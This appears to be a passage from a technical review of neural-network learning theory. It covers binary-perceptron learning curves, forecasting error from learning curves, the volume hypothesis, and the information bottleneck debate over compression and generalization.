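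| Overlap R | Weights that differ | Error | Entropy per weight | −ln(1 − error) | Examples per weight needed to empty the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33.3% | 0.562 | 0.405 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25.3% | 0.423 | 0.292 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20.5% | 0.325 | 0.229 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14.4% | 0.199 | 0.155 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.68 |

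The last column peaks at 1.448, near R = 0.7. As α rises towards 1.448, the bound on the error falls gradually to about 25%. It then drops straight to zero, because every shell closer to the target is already empty.

Those inner shells empty early because they contain so few networks. With 1,000 weights, only 1,000 networks differ from the target in a single weight. Each has an error of about 2%, so after 340 examples about one of them remains on average. Continuous weights prevent such a jump because there are always networks still closer to the target.

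The usual argument, without shells, would require roughly 34,000 examples to guarantee perfect generalization with 1,000 weights, compared with about 1,450 here. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already obtained the value 1.448, but Haussler and colleagues bounded the whole learning curve. Baum and Lyuu had earlier proved, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough when the inputs are also +1s and −1s.

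Haussler and colleagues report that the replica method puts the actual transition lower, at 1.245, and that computer enumeration of networks with up to 32 weights agrees with this picture. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula for a broad class of single-layer models and gave the threshold as 1.249. The shell bound is higher because similar networks tend to fit the same training sets. Between the actual transition and the bound, so many wrong networks fit a few unusual training sets that the average count is large, although none fit a typical set.

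With 2^N possible targets, the initial entropy is one bit per weight, so learning up to the transition is about 80% efficient in Denker and colleagues' terms. Finding the rule by computer can take more data. Barbier and colleagues report that an efficient message-passing algorithm succeeds only above about 1.493 examples per weight.

### Other rules, and noise

The curve can also depend heavily on which rule is the target. Haussler and colleagues considered rules that answer 1 only when every input in a chosen list is on. If the list is empty, the true answer is always 1, and each random example eliminates about half of the inputs that could still be on the list. With 1,000 inputs, ten examples leave about one on average, and 20 leave about 0.001. But if the true answer is always 0, the learning curve for the same set of rules is a slow power law. A bound that depends only on the architecture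 is the same for both targets.

Noise can remove the jump. Haussler and colleagues extended their bound to unrealizable rules by bounding the probability that a worse network matches or beats the best one on the training set. In a version of the perceptron problem where every candidate had at least a certain fraction of its weights wrong, the bound showed no jump once the lowest possible error exceeded about 1.2%. With noisy inputs, a jump remained up to a minimum error of about 2%, but it no longer led to the best possible performance. Using replica calculations, Sporre similarly found in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that a perceptron with binary weights still has a transition at low noise, but not to optimal learning.

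The theory has an important advantage over the ensemble calculations because, for a realizable rule, it covers every network that fits the examples, however the trainer found it. But the proof applies only to finite sets of networks, and the sum over shells diverges when the weights are continuous. Calculating s(ε) also requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. Haussler and colleagues called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and a designer with a real task would usually lack the information it needs.

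### Forecasting a real network's error

At Bell Labs, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves* (1993), took a more practical approach. The group included Solla, Vapnik and Denker. They wanted to know which of several network designs would do best on a large database without training them all on it. Simply picking the best design on a small sample is risky, because learning curves can cross. They assumed that for large m the test and training errors approach a common value a from opposite sides:

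test error = a + b/m^γ

training error = a − b/m^γ

The sum of the two errors is 2a, and their difference is 2b/m^γ. Both are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic scales, from which one can read a, b and γ. For example, if the test error is 8% and the training error 4% at 2,000 examples, a is 6%. If γ = 1, the test error at 20,000 examples should be 6.2%.

Cortes and colleagues first tried this on a linear classifier with 256 inputs, which they trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They fitted the lines to training sets of up to 2,560 examples and forecast the errors up to 15,360 very accurately. The harder test used LeNet, the laboratory's digit-reading network, and a new version with additional feature maps. After 12,000 examples, the new version was clearly going to outperform the old one, but training it on the full set of 60,000 would take three weeks. Using three measured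 points, they predicted that its error after full training would be less than half that of the old network. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast.

This is good evidence that real learning curves can be regular enough to extrapolate, but weaker evidence for the statistical mechanics, since the experimenters estimated the constants from the data. The theory did predict values of γ between 1/2 and 1, as they observed. But they also found that γ was smaller when the final error a was larger, and no theory they knew of explained this. The later bounds of Haussler and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In the simplest of them, the excess error falls first as 1/α and then only as 1/√α, and the slower stage begins earlier when the lowest achievable error is larger.

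The method also requires a training error above zero. If a network fits every training set perfectly, the sum of the training and test errors equals the test error, which keeps falling instead of staying at 2a.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

The ensemble theories assume that a trained network resembles a random draw from the networks that fit the data. Vapnik had already conjectured that backpropagation, the standard form of gradient descent for layered networks, reaches only a limited subset of the functions an architecture can compute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an April 2026 paper, proposes a theory centred on the dynamics of training.

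The direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training set, then compare how well it generalizes with a network trained by gradient descent. This random sampling, now called Guess and Check, is the same elimination procedure that Schwartz and colleagues had studied. If the randomly drawn networks generalize as well as the trained ones, networks that generalize must occupy most of the weight space that fits the data, a claim known as the volume hypothesis.

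Early results suggested that gradient descent resembles random sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found Guess and Check generalized about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. Mingard and colleagues offered evidence in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step, behaves approximately like a random draw weighted by Bayes' rule.

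Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison more carefully, keeping only networks with zero training error from both methods. Gradient descent generalized better, and widening the networks increased its advantage. They attributed the earlier agreement to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized the networks and normalized the loss. However, Peleg and Hein's training sets had at most 32 examples from two classes. A random function fits 32 examples only once in about 4.3 billion tries, so Guess and Check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows.

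*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids this problem by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to accept a change that leads to an accuracy combination it has already visited often. This drives it towards rare networks that blind sampling would never find, and it computes the estimate from its record of visits. Schwartz and colleagues had to enumerate every network to obtain similar information.

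Pakman and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 pictures of digits or clothing. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. This may reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets. Yang and colleagues found that the most common accuracy among networks with low training loss was often as good as that of gradient descent. Still, 600 pictures is a small training set, and networks with binary weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

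Even where the volume hypothesis holds, it doesn't explain why good networks take up so much space. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple functions, which many weight settings can compute. They review theoretical work in which Buzaglo and colleagues quantify the effect on learning. If a random network computes the target rule with probability p, Guess and Check needs about log(1/p) examples, however many weights there are. The formula for exhaustive learning led to a similar logarithm.

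The result also depends on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the reconstruction of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, in some versions with a nonlinear function between them. They proved that, for a class of networks that includes linear ones, Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In the linear case, this happens because the entries of the product become nearly independent when the network is very wide, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can generalize well on such problems, so the choice of training method matters here.

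Depth had the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess and Check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one, so a deep network is biased toward simple matrices even before training. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also supports random sampling in linear networks, giving an upper bound on the number of examples that networks drawn this way need to generalize. Experiments with 1,000 random near-fits for each of three depths were consistent with the bound. In Alexander and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth they tried.

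## The information bottleneck: compressing an input while keeping what predicts the output

The learning-curve theories concern which settings of the weights survive a set of training examples. In the 1990s Tishby took up a different question, how much of an input a system needs to keep to predict something else. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gave a general answer. All three worked outside Bell Labs when they wrote it. Tishby was at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, where William Bialek also worked, and Fernando Pereira was at AT&T's Shannon Laboratory.

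The method had a forerunner in *Distributional clustering of English words* (1993), in which Pereira, Tishby and Lillian Lee grouped words by the contexts in which they occur. "Tea" and "coffee", for instance, appear with many of the same verbs, so one cluster can stand for both with little loss of information. The 1999 paper lists this work among the successful applications of the bottleneck method.

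### Letting a second variable decide what matters

Information theory already had a way to study lossy compression, called rate-distortion theory. The user supplies a distortion function, which measures how bad it is to replace an input x with a codeword x̃, and the theory finds the fewest bits that keep the average distortion below a chosen level. The distortion function is hard to choose because it depends on what the user wants to keep. A transcript of a conversation takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps everything for a reader who wants only the words, but it loses much of what someone would need to identify the speakers. Nobody knows how to write down the correct distortion function for sound in either case.

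Tishby and colleagues replaced the distortion function with a second variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's name. The codeword should keep few bits about the input X but many about Y. The method therefore looks for the assignment probabilities p(x̃|x) that minimize

I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y)

Here, I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. The constant β sets the tradeoff between compression and prediction, because an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0, every input gets the same codeword. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed.

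### The equations and the algorithm

The best assignment satisfies three equations:

p(x̃|x) = p(x̃) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x̃)]) / Z(x,β)

p(y|x̃) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|x̃)

p(x̃) = Σₓ p(x̃|x) p(x)

Z makes the probabilities for each input add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

which measures how much worse Y is predicted by q than by the true distribution p. An input therefore tends to get a codeword that makes nearly the same predictions about Y as the input itself.

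Tishby and colleagues derived this divergence as their distortion function from the aim of keeping information about Y, rather than choosing it in advance. Averaged over inputs and codewords, the divergence equals I(X;Y) − I(X̃;Y), the information about Y that the code loses. As Bialek points out in *Learning, complexity and relevant information*, the user never has to say what makes two inputs similar.

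Each of the three equations depends on the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates the three distributions in turn. No step can increase I(X̃;X) + β × (average divergence), which is never negative, so the procedure converges. But it may not converge to the best solution, because this quantity is convex in each distribution separately but not in all three together. For example, if all the codewords start with identical predictions, every update leaves them identical, even when a more detailed code would be better.

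The first equation has the same exponential form as the Gibbs distribution over weights in the theory of Levin, Tishby and Solla, but β no longer multiplies a training error, because the bottleneck method has no training examples. Tishby and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of X and Y was known and set aside the problem of estimating it from a sample, so the original method is a theory of compression rather than generalization.

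### A small example

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs. The probability that y = 1 is 0.9 for two of them and 0.1 for the other two. Identifying the input takes 2 bits, and knowing it gives 0.53 bits of information about y. The two inputs in each pair give the same probabilities for y, so the divergence between their distributions is zero and merging the inputs loses no information about y. A code with one codeword per pair needs 1 bit and keeps all 0.53 bits about y.

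Any further compression loses some information about y. The table shows the best solution at several values of β.

| β | Chance that an input gets its own pair's codeword | Bits kept about the input | Bits kept about y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | one codeword for all | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

No code for this problem can keep more than 0.8² = 0.64 bits about y for each bit about the input, where 0.8 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. A single codeword is therefore best until β reaches 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Above that value the codeword splits in two, and the two codewords move apart gradually. In larger problems, further splits at higher values of β produce a hierarchy of finer clusters. Physicists recognize these splits as phase transitions.

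### The claim about deep learning

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the method to layered networks by treating the values T of each hidden layer as a codeword for the input X. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so once a layer loses information about the input or the correct answer Y, later layers cannot recover it. Each layer can be plotted as a point in an "information plane", with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other.

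Tishby and Zaslavsky also connected compression with generalization. With n training examples, the estimate of I(T;Y) can be wrong by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of possible answers and K is the effective number of codewords, about 2 to the power of I(X;T). Each extra bit that T keeps about the input doubles K, so keeping the same accuracy takes four times as many examples. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization", but their argument shows only that it improves a worst-case guarantee. As with the VC dimension, a network can perform well where the guarantee is poor.

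Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed with an experiment in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). A later version forms part of Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The two trained small networks, with layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2, on a yes-or-no rule with 12 binary inputs, which give 4,096 possible patterns. The hidden units used the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

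They trained 50 networks with different starting weights on 85% of the patterns and averaged the results. During the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the answer. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input, although nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded simplicity. The layers ended up close to the best trade-off theoretically possible.

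Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Once the training error is small, the gradient's variation from batch to batch is larger than its average size, so the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift erases details of the input that are not needed to predict the output.

This account makes three claims that each need separate evidence: layers compress their inputs during training, networks that compress more generalize better, and compression is the reason they generalize.

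### Whether layers compress their inputs

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why the true mutual information in an ordinary network without internal noise cannot fall as the experiment suggested. With tanh units, almost any setting of the weights gives each of the 4,096 inputs its own hidden values, even if some differ only after many decimal places. The hidden values therefore identify the input, and I(X;T) stays at 12 bits throughout training. Only the binned estimate can change, and it approaches a constant 12 bits as the bins shrink.

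In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues traced the apparent compression to the tanh function. They reproduced the two phases using the original code, but the compression disappeared when they replaced tanh with the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on images of digits, using a different method of estimating information.

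A network with a single hidden unit shows the mechanism. As its weight grows during training, the tanh outputs at first spread over more bins, so the measured information rises. Eventually nearly all of them fall in the two end bins, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they don't collect in a top bin. Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and found about the same compression. This is strong evidence against the explanation that random drift causes the compression.

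Goldfeld and colleagues then made the question meaningful by building a little random noise into every hidden unit of the network, so that the information is finite and can fall. In the noisy version of the 2017 network it fell as the hidden units' responses to inputs with the same answer moved so close together that the noise blurred them. They concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring this clustering, which also happens in networks without noise.

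According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), one response to Saxe and colleagues said that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Shwartz-Ziv's thesis objects more specifically that they set the bins for ReLU networks from the largest output in any layer at any time, although the typical size of outputs differs between layers and changes during training.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to the network's current outputs. They did find compression without a saturating function, but the amount varied greatly with the starting weights. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh, while Shwartz-Ziv cites several studies that did find it in such networks. Spiridonov,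 Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) review this literature in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* and note that the results depend heavily on the estimation method.

The most recent evidence in favour comes from language models. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the open model OLMo2 saved at different stages of training. They treated the preceding text as X and the following text as Y, and estimated information from how the directions of the model's internal vectors were distributed. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the vectors first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the preceding text. The change came at about the point where the prediction error levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but never compressed much.

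This extends the two-phase pattern far beyond small networks. But the estimator is a smoother form of binning, so the result probably shows clustering as well. Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as nearly optimal, but they measured this against the line where the two kinds of information are equal. They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit, which depends on the data.

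### Whether compression accompanies generalization

The original experiment already contained a counterexample. When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers still compressed the input but lost information about the correct answer in the process. In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv attributes the overfitting mainly to the compression phase. Saxe and colleagues also found that tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns continued to compress while they overfitted.

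Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks, for which they could calculate the generalization error and, after assuming a fixed amount of noise, the information. None of these networks compressed, but some generalized well and others overfitted badly.

Part of the difficulty is that total information may be the wrong thing to measure. In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, as one would expect from the bottleneck theory. But the fall came while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and its total information about the input kept rising, so measuring only the total would have missed the compression.

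The positive associations that researchers have found are limited. Chelombiev and colleagues found one only for the last layer. Across 47 open language models, Conklin and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between average scores on six benchmarks and the ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text. The models also differed in size, data and training methods, any of which could affect both quantities.

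### Whether compression causes generalization

A better test is to prevent compression and see whether generalization suffers. Goldfeld and colleagues did this with their noisy tanh network by adding a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of equal length. Few units saturated, the clusters did not form, and compression almost vanished. Accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. This network did not need compression to generalize, but the result comes from only one small network, and the penalty may have helped in other ways.

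Invertible networks provide stronger evidence for this point. Jacobsen and colleagues designed image classifiers whose input can be reconstructed exactly from the hidden layers, and these performed about as well as the best ordinary networks of the time. Shwartz-Ziv replies that such networks may gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the final step can discard the irrelevant part. That is plausible, but it changes the claim. Any classifier discards most of its input when it outputs a label, so compression at that step cannot explain why some classifiers generalize better than others.

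The theoretical argument also had a gap, because it treated the encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into hidden values, as fixed in advance, but the encoder is learned from the training examples. Suppose an encoder looks up each training input in a table and outputs the stored yes-or-no answer. Its output is extremely compressed, with at most 1 bit about the input, but the encoder has only memorized the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues closed the gap in 2023 by adding a term for how much information the encoder itself contains about the training examples. The guarantee therefore requires both compressed hidden layers and an encoder that does not depend too closely on its training data. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the 2023 result was the first rigorous generalization bound based on the information bottleneck.

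Yang and colleagues showed that the added term is no larger than the length of a code that describes the network's weights. This links the bottleneck to the Minimum Description Length principle and resembles Denker and Wittner's estimate of the bits needed to write down the weights. To avoid encoding millions of weights directly, Yang and colleagues divide the training set into blocks. They train on the first blocks, use the network's predictions to encode the labels of the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. The prequential regret is the total code length minus the length that the final network would need for the same labels.

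They tested it on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test error was 0.92. The correlation with that gap was 0.72 for a measure that combined the information in a hidden layer with the information in its encoder, and 0.08 for the information in the weights alone.

These results favour description length as a predictor, but the regret's success has a simple explanation. Each block is new to the network that encodes it, so the total code length is the area under a learning curve, with error measured by the logarithm of the predicted probability. Networks that predicted new examples poorly during training also tended to have a large gap at the end. This correlation does not show that a short description made the other networks generalize.

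The guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive from the regret does not show it either, because it is too weak to rule out any test error. Its proof includes the length of a description of which examples were in the training set. Suppose a network gets all its training examples right and all its test examples wrong. If the same examples were divided at random, the chance that every wrong answer would land in the test set is one divided by the number of possible divisions. The guarantee excludes only outcomes less likely than that.
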